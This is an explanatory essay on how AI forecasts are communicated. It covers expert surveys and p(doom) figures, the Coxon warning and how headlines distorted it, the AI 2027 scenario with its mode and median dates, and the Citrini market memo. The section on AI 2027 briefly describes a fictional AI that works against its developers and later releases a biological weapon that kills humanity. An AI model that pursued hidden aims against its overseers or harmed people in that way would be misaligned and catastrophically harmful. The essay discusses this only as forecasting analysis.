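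Dietterich doubts that most respondents performed "a careful risk analysis". Grace largely agrees, calling the answers rough estimates and saying it is better to respond with further analysis than to act on the exact figures. She defends publishing them because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim even if all its forecasts are badly wrong.

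Answers in later surveys depended heavily on who was asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard University almost the same question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%. The researchers attributed much of the difference to who had chosen to attend. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that this partly explained their disagreement. Familiarity with these concepts could make people better informed, or people who are already worried could be more likely to read about safety.

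### Specialists against skilled forecasters

If nobody can score a forecast of extinction, one alternative is to ask people who have forecast well on other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3% among AI specialists and 0.4% among superforecasters. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for good ones, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

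By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's shorter-term questions, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. It happened in July of that year, so the specialists did better on that question, having given the outcome nearly four times the probability. But people who had done well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who had done badly, so we can't use these results to decide which group to believe about 2100.

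### One word, many dooms

Within the AI industry, people call their personal estimate of catastrophe their *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". Newspapers like to line these figures up. The following come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Field's survey and an interview with the gossip site TMZ:

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
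| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years, if companies don't rein AI in |
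| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | About zero | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |

Amodei's 25% is higher than Hinton's range, but Amodei may be less worried about extinction, because things can go really badly without everyone dying. Hubinger and Coxon appear to agree, but only Coxon's figure is conditional. Few of these numbers can be ranked against each other based on the available wording.

### How "could" became 2030

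On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*).

The sentence gives a date but no probability. It describes what other people think is possible, and it would be true whether they put the chance at 50% or 1%. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added a personal estimate of over 10% "within the next decade" (by 2036).

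Journalists soon combined the two. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, took the percentage from Hubinger, the date from Coxon, and credited the result to Coxon, although the article underneath attributed Hubinger's figure correctly. The change is large. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction in the first four would be:

1 − 0.9^(4/10) ≈ 4%

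Hubinger might well not spread the 10% evenly over time, but the post didn't put all of it before 2030. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* made the opposite swap by putting Hubinger's longer period in Coxon's warning, inside quotation marks.

Other headlines kept "could" but emphasized the date. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) promised readers "how much time we have left", then reported a 10% chance of extinction over ten years if companies didn't get things in check. Even under that condition, the estimate implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade. The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) presented the warning as Coxon's own and omitted the claim that AI developers believed it, though its summary kept the condition that nobody slows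 AI development.

The biggest change was in i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, whose headline had Coxon saying that "the scenario in which we all die is coming soon". In the CNN interview that the article quotes, Coxon saw "a very real possibility" that AI would start improving itself within a year or two, beginning a phase in which "there is a chance that we could all die". Coxon then added, "That is coming soon", apparently meaning the phase rather than the deaths.

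The rebuttals then addressed the prediction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a post called *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), whose full title ends "by 2030". Someone who gives extinction a 4% chance by 2030 also thinks it probably won't happen by then, so the title contradicts the headlines more than it contradicts Hubinger. In the post itself, Marcus goes further, arguing that nobody has convincingly explained how even a superintelligent machine would kill every last person. He still valued Coxon's thread as testimony about what people inside these companies think, which was the part Coxon was best placed to know, though it did not hold for everyone. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who shared the alarm but wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction".

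### Is a bad number better than none?

Gold (2026), a software engineer, thinks Hubinger should have followed Wolfe's example. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment science team will assume the figure is based on data and on a field with a record of success, when it is based on neither. Gold says experts can explain how things might go wrong, and warn people, "without making up numbers". American intelligence analysts made a similar point in a 2007 report on Iraq, writing that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

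According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

But when an expert doesn't give a number, listeners supply their own. In Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff recalls a 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on that phrase, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The non-medical experts in the bird flu survey were also well informed, but if Fischhoff is right that they inferred their 60% from the doctors' evident concern, then alarm without a number led them to a probability four times the doctors' own estimate.

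Another example is Coxon's warning of a threat that "could kill us all by the end of the decade," which frightened millions of people. Many of them must have imagined odds well above the 10% over ten years that Coxon gave when TMZ asked.

Gold is right about what people wrongly infer from a percentage, but withholding the number doesn't stop them from drawing conclusions. Explaining what kind of number it is would work better. Davila Montenegro asks editors to state whether a probability is someone's judgement or comes from a specified model, and to keep qualifying words in the headline. Giving a range would also help, because "Somewhere between 3% and 30%, and I can't defend it more closely than that" is harder to mistake for a measurement than ">10%".

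How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of extinction a well-meaning government should accept in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring. If that limit were 0.1%, the superforecasters' 0.4% and Hinton's 20% would both exceed it, and a government could act without knowing who was right. With a limit of 2%, its choice would depend on which estimate it believed.

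## AI 2027: a scenario dated by its most likely year

Journalists gave Jacob Coxon's warning about AI a firmer date than Coxon had given it. Seventeen months earlier, on 3 April 2025, a team of forecasters had published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, a company builds an AI far better than people at every mental task by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

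Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, and his co-authors called the scenario their "best guess". Yet when it came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms humans was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026, newspapers compared the 2027 in the title with the team's newer dates and reported a delay.

### The story and its authors

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He was already known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, it predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the publication date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that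 followed.

Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean also worked on the scenario, and Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027. The AIs improve themselves over the rest of the year and become superintelligent in December. By then OpenBrain's staff have found signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives has voted on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, hand more of the economy to AI, and die in 2030 when it releases a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design that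 works.

Lifland says in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team added a second ending partly so that readers would not overestimate its confidence in the first. But the two endings diverge only late in 2027, so although humanity's fate differs between them, the AI that decides it arrives at almost the same date in both.

### Part story, part forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented their story partly as a scenario and partly as a forecast. They called it "one of many possible futures" but also wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose endorsement they printed, called it a "scenario-type prediction".

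AI 2027 came with separate forecasts on computing power, security, the goals that AIs might develop, and dates. Two versions of the model for dates gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers. Lifland suspected that the model left things out, so his own estimate was 2030. He added a year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

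The year in the title began as a median forecast. When the team started the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. By February 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly kept its dates. By publication, no one on the team still had a median of 2027, though it was still close to the year each of them thought most likely.

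AI 2027 included warnings about uncertainty from the start. The April 2025 text, which a user called Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, comes with Kokotajlo's remark that "We are highly uncertain, of course" and a box explaining that the forecast up to 2026 is much better grounded than the rest.

That box may still have misled some readers. It describes AIs going from research engineers to "eclipsing all humans at all tasks" over the course of 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The team meant the speed of the change, since it added that it could be up to five times slower or faster. But readers who see "2027" and "median guess" in neighbouring sentences will probably take 2027 as the median date.

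Lifland also acknowledges a problem with building a story out of likely events. Suppose that every month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The most likely month is always an ordinary one, so a writer who picks the likeliest event each time will never include a surprise. But the chance of getting through all 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 without one is:

0.97³³ ≈ 37%

There would probably be at least one surprise. Some surprises would speed up AI development, but a war that stopped the supply of chips could delay it by years, and no breakthrough can shorten it by more than the time remaining. A scenario without surprises therefore tends to date events too early.

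### How the most likely year can come before the median

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of AGI. The numbers are invented, and no single year after 2030 is more likely than 2030.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
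| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | |

The mode is 2027, which has a 16% probability, more than any other year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while being 76% sure that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it. Forecasts for new inventions often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can't arrive before today but could take many decades.

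Suppose a journalist asks a forecaster in April for the most likely year for AGI to arrive and is told "2027". In January the journalist asks for the year by which AGI has even odds of arriving and is told "2030". The journalist then reports that AGI has slipped by three years, although the forecaster has not changed any of the numbers in the table.

The median can also change while the mode stays the same. If the forecaster moves three percentage points of probability from 2028 to the years after 2030, the total by the end of 2030 falls to 49%. The median becomes 2031, and 2027 is still the most likely year.

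### The articles of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers wrote about it. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported "about a three-year delay".

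The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the mistakes into three groups.

Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Inc reported in a headline that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, AI doesn't kill anyone until 2030, and then in only one ending. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of an out-of-control AI killing all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

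Another mistake, the one in the invented example, was to compare the old most likely year with a new date of a different kind. The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all did this. The Guardian did so despite reporting that 2027 was a "most likely" guess, and The Independent despite calling it "the most likely year", though it left those words out of its bullet-point summary. A reporter can copy the label correctly and still not see that it makes the later comparison invalid.

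The new date was itself awkward, because it was the model's result with every input set to its median, which is not the same as the median of the results. Suppose a project has two steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a model run on median inputs gives two years. But both steps are quick only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the median for the whole project is eleven years. The gap in the team's model was presumably much smaller, but the team says the two figures can differ significantly.

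Finally, the newspapers attributed the forecast to the wrong person. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings because he was its first author, as stated in a note beside the graphs, but the newspapers credited the results to Kokotajlo, who is better known. At the time, Lifland's median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The seven-year gap between "2027" and "2034" therefore reflects some real change of mind, but also the difference between a mode and another kind of estimate, and between two people's forecasts.

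### How far the team had really moved

To measure the real change, one has to compare medians with medians, for the same person and the same milestone. The AI Futures Project gives this history for AGI:

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
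| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the team assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" was therefore close to the truth, although its journalists used a comparison that could have shown a three-year delay even if no forecast had changed. The team was right about the method, but readers who concluded that its members had become less bullish were correct. Kokotajlo's summary on X, that their timelines were now "a bit longer still", somewhat understated the change.

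The most likely year had moved less. In an AXRP interview released in August 2026 but recorded some time earlier, Lifland said that year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them.

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, partly because he had corrected errors in the team's model. Kokotajlo said in August that he broadly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's reasons are probably those in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which argues that unusually fast progress had seemed quite possible in 2025 but had not happened, and that fully automating AI research before 2028 would now probably need a breakthrough that broke the trend.

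### Did the team invite the misreading?

Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that the name was "definitely a contributing factor" in people's focus on one year, and said the team had not expected them to focus on it so much. The title leaves out "most likely", so people who never opened the scenario learned the date without that qualification.

A critic who blogs as titotal, a computational physicist, aimed at the technical material around the story. The complaint was that a gripping tale with appendices, graphs and simulation code looks like the output of rigorous research, while the modelling underneath was weak. In one version of the model, the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then even infinitely many doublings take only:

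4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whether it starts with tasks that take an hour or a millionth of a second. Because the curve gives an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today, it is poor evidence that the date is near. It can still be a fair approximation over a short stretch, and the team gave it only about a 40% chance of being the right curve.

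Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model. He rejected the broader claim that such forecasts have little value, and told AXRP that titotal had been too dismissive of them. The team argues, reasonably, that concrete dates let other people disagree precisely and let everyone check later who was right.

Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario in 2025 as "a work of fiction, not a work of science", though he allowed "some very small probability" of events going exactly as described. Kokotajlo and Lifland could agree that the probability was small, since Lifland gave even the AI's goals in the story only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. But when Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going more slowly than in the scenario, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated the scenario as a scheduled event that had been called off. Marcus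 also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was furious at having been "sold a bill of goods".

If Krishnan did feel cheated, he had taken the scenario for something like a promise, which would be good evidence that the label had not reached people who mattered. Marcus went on to claim, with little proof, that America had built its "entire national policy" around the idea of imminent AGI. Vice-President JD Vance did read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but that does not show that the government based its policy on it.

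In a note added to the scenario's introduction on 22 November 2025, the team wrote that they don't know when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The correct label was therefore on the front page more than a month before the January articles, but a correct comparison also required the dates of the medians, which the note didn't give. The AI Futures Project admits that it had not reported its old medians, or its new mode, very prominently. In January it published both, and changed the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. That will stop people from attributing Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, although a visitor who doesn't read the note could now make the opposite mistake.

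### From slower to faster in 2026

The team could soon check the early part of the story against events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the story's pace. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace that becomes:

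21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

They expected it to take longer, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. In July they revised the pace to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to December 2028. Even at the slower pace, the critical period would come only a year or so later than in the story, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's description of the whole scenario as a fantasy.

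Meanwhile the forecasts had begun to move back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", their term for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become slightly earlier again.

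Between those two updates the team published *AI 2040*, which is a proposal. Axios reported that the team wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing AI companies to be more open. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had carried the label "not a recommendation or exhortation". The titles don't show that 2027 is a guess and 2040 a goal, so *AI 2040* can look like the earlier forecast pushed back by thirteen years.

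METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By that measure, the real world was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, so they also looked for what was wrong with the model.

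All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in August, had then given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

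The forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. The post's full title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits this condition. In the same post, the team calls for an industry-wide pause, so it hopes the condition will not be met. If companies take the advice, 2027 could pass without such an AI. The forecast would not have been wrong, because, as with the CDC's Ebola figures, its condition would not have been met.

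### Other forecasters' doubts

Some people who take the danger seriously thought the team had gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility", and advises them to have plans that still work if it takes longer.

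Tadepalli (2026) makes a more specific objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that METR's findings are about how far AI is automating AI research and don't show that an AI brilliant at AI research will soon be brilliant at everything else. Other fields may need data that is slow to collect. People who expected AI to get stuck at that point therefore have no reason to change their minds. This objection seems right, and it counts against the 35–65% figure much more than against the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

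Tadepalli quotes the range accurately but then sums it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". This summary turns a range centred on even odds into a prediction, and it also changes the milestone. Lifland uses "superintelligence" only for an AI whose lead over the best human is at least twice the best human's lead over an average human. His median date for that has been later than his median for AGI.

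### What became of the "postponement"

Marcus was right that the team had moved its dates back in 2025. But "postponed" was the wrong word, because the scenario had a probability, not a fixed date. That probability fell during 2025 and has since risen. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November 2026 the lowest figure in the team's range was 35%, so its members think the scenario's timing is a good deal more likely than they did when newspapers were reporting the delay.

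That doesn't prove the team right, and the longer timelines of January didn't prove Marcus right either. He had written flatly that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That is also a forecast, and a far more confident one than any the team has made about 2027.

If 2027 ends with no AGI and no deliberate slowdown, that will be weaker evidence than people may expect. It will favour a forecaster at the bottom of the team's 35–65% range over one at the top by less than two to one.

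## The Citrini memo: a labelled thought exercise and a market fall

Kokotajlo and colleagues had called *AI 2027* their best guess. The investment research firm Citrini Research instead described its own story about AI, in the preface, as "a scenario, not a prediction". *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) came out on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 800 points, and several commentators blamed the story.

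### A memo from June 2028

Citrini wrote the piece as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, based on an idea from its co-author, Alap Shah. In the memo's scenario, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen 38% from its peak of close to 8,000 in October 2026.

In the memo's scenario, AI coding tools are good enough by 2026 for a company to build its own version of a program it rents, so it demands a discount or cancels. Software firms respond by laying off staff and spending the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and because software firms often charge per user, they lose a licence each time a customer cuts a job.

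AI assistants then start shopping on people's behalf. They compare every delivery app, cancel forgotten subscriptions and avoid card fees, which hurts companies such as DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express. More office workers lose their jobs. Many of them were well paid, and the top tenth of earners account for over half of consumer spending, so sales fall across the economy. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs.

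The losses then reach lenders. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. The customer-service firm Zendesk defaults on $5 billion of loans. Life insurers funded some of this kind of lending with households' savings, so they are soon in trouble too. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco are down 11% in a year, and investors doubt whether laid-off professionals can repay their share of America's $13 trillion in mortgages.

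One might expect falling sales to slow companies' spending on AI. Citrini answers with the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. This step makes sense, but another is shakier. Citrini supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending, the kind people can do without, by 3–4%. It also puts white-collar workers' share of that spending at about 75%. If 2% of them stopped such spending altogether, the loss would be:

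0.02 × 0.75 = 1.5%

The rest would have to come from layoffs among the highest earners, or from employed people saving more out of fear. Citrini describes both effects but does not show that they are large enough to double the loss.

### Monday's fall and the headlines

The Dow closed at its low for the day and only 27% of stocks rose, according to DePorre (2026). A fall of 800 points is about 1.6% when the index is near 50,000. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reports that many of the stocks named in the memo "tanked". Small also reports that IBM fell 13% and that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. Citrini had not mentioned any of those four companies.

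Many journalists kept the label. Small and Fortune (2026) both called the scenario "hypothetical", and DePorre noted that the authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Others dropped the label, sometimes only in the headline. IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* describes the memo as "financial fiction" in its text. GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) also overstates the scenario's 38% fall in share prices as a halving. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) uses neither "scenario" nor "prediction" in its headline.

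Turakhiya (2026), in *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*, kept the word "potential" but led with a fall to 3,500. In the memo, the index falls that far, 57% in total, only if the mortgage market cracks later in 2028, which is a worse case within an already bad scenario.

### Did the memo cause the fall?

DePorre called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

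According to TheStreet Pro, the financial media spent most of Monday blaming the market's fall on President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. The article's writer agreed that tariffs had hurt the market, but thought fear of AI had hurt it more. Investors had already sold shares because of AI in several waves in the year before the memo, and an earlier essay with a similar message had drawn 85 million views on social media, according to Fortune (2026).

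A good test would be to compare the companies named in the memo with similar ones it left out. If the memo caused the losses, the named companies should have fallen further. The large losses at IBM and the three software firms suggest that investors were selling anything they thought AI might replace, or that those companies had problems of their own. The memo probably contributed to Monday's 800-point fall, but nobody can tell from the size of the fall how much it contributed.

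### Why investors might sell on a scenario they don't believe

Readers could easily forget Citrini's label once the story began. The memo looks like an ordinary investor report, with stock tickers, an unemployment figure 0.3 points worse than expected, and invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. It also gives Kevin Warsh, as chair of the Federal Reserve, a line about a "daisy chain" of bets. The text returns to February 2026 only in its last few paragraphs, so anyone who shared an extract probably left out both that reminder and the opening label. Citrini also had a reputation for spotting good investments early, including in AI, so its subscribers were used to acting on what it wrote.

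Alarming figures alone can't explain the reaction. The Fed's bank-test scenario for 2026 has 10% unemployment, almost the same as the memo's, and much larger falls in share prices (58%) and house prices (30%). But investors are used to the Fed's scenarios, which don't name companies that would suffer. Citrini named some and offered a new explanation of how a crash might happen.

Investors also have a reason to react to unlikely events, because a share's price should reflect bad outcomes as well as the expected one. Suppose a share is worth $100 if no crisis comes and $62 if one does. An investor who gives the crisis a 1% chance, and then reads something that raises it to 5%, will value the share at:

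Before: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 62 = $99.62

After: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 62 = $98.10

That is a fall of 1.5%, about the size of the Dow's, even though the investor is still 95% sure that the crisis won't happen. So selling in response to a scenario can be rational if it reveals a risk that prices don't yet reflect. The same reasoning doesn't easily explain IBM's 13% fall. Even if the crisis would make IBM worthless, the probability of the crisis would have to rise by about 13 percentage points in one day.

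It is harder to say whether the memo told investors anything new. TheStreet Pro's writer had been discussing the same fears "for quite some time". But an investor who knew about the risky software loans and had not thought about the life insurers funding them could have learned something from seeing the two connected. Others may have sold simply because they expected everyone else to. Fortune quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, as saying that people judge the economy "through the sensationalized media output of their smartphone".

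### Citadel's rebuttal and the founder's regret

Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, quotes Flight's joke that economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead, yet can apparently infer job destruction "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack. Citrini had not claimed to be certain that jobs would be destroyed.

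Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. Lichtenberg contrasted this with Citrini's supposed claim that software jobs are "currently" collapsing, but the memo dates the sharp fall in advertisements to November and December 2026. Real figures from early 2026 could only count against the first layoffs in the story. Lichtenberg also called the memo fiction in one paragraph and in another wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath".

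Flight's better arguments are about the mechanism. Citrini describes a spiral with "no natural brake", but Flight proposes one. Flight argues that if companies everywhere try to replace office workers at once, they will bid up the price of computing power until people are cheaper for some tasks. Citrini assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper. Who is right depends on how fast the supply of chips and electricity can grow, and the memo's two-year timetable allows little time for delays.

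Flight also argues that money saved on wages doesn't disappear, because shareholders spend it, invest it or pay tax on it. Flight says the scenario would require labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing. That goes too far, because if $100 moves from workers who would spend $90 of it to shareholders who spend or invest $60, demand still falls by $30. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed the Financial Times to the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. It shows that workers can miss out on the gains from new technology for decades, though a long stagnation is very different from a crash within two years.

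Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he would never have released the memo for free if he had known it could move the market, according to GMT8 Press. Charging would have meant fewer readers, but those who paid would have been the most likely to trade on it.

### The scenario as a bet

Within weeks the prediction exchange Kalshi opened a market on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028. A "yes" contract pays $1 if at least three of these five things happen, under the rules reproduced in Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*:

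- Unemployment exceeds 10%.
- The S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the market opened.
- House prices fall more than 10% in a year in any one of six large cities.
- Workers' share of gross domestic income (GDI), the total income earned in the economy, falls below 50% in any quarter, as first reported.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier in any month.

In March, Kalshi reported that traders had raised the odds from about 10% to over 30%, with more than $14 million traded. Solflare lists a "yes" contract at 31 cents, which implies a probability of roughly 31%. But the price also depends on how long people are willing to tie up their money in a bet that may take two years to pay out, and some may buy it as insurance.

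That number is not the probability of Citrini's story, because none of the five conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of them, since shares, house prices and consumer prices all fell far enough. Kalshi nevertheless wrote that its market "suggests the threat is more plausible than some may think", though it added that the scenario would more likely remain hypothetical.

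One condition now appears to have been met without any crash. Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of GDI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Much depends on the measure, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of GDP at 52.8% for the second quarter, as Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports. To see what crossing one line does to such a bet, suppose that each condition had a 10% chance and that they were independent:

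At least three of five: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

At least two of the other four: 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%

The chance of a payout rises about sixfold, even though unemployment, shares and house prices are no closer to their limits. In reality the conditions are linked, since a deep recession would bring several at once, so the true probabilities are higher.

### Jobs and shares in December 2026

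Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the latest fall came for "the wrong reason": the workforce shrank by about 178,000 and employers cut 6,000 jobs. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could in principle drive people out of the workforce without raising the unemployment rate. But the number of people outside the workforce who want a job also fell, by 547,000, which makes it less likely that this happened in November.

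Low unemployment doesn't yet contradict the memo, in which unemployment stays fairly low through late 2026 and the recession comes in 2027. Interest rates are a better test so far. In the memo, investors expect weak spending, and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over the four months after October 2026. On 4 December the actual yield was 5.02%, and investors expected the Fed to raise rates, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

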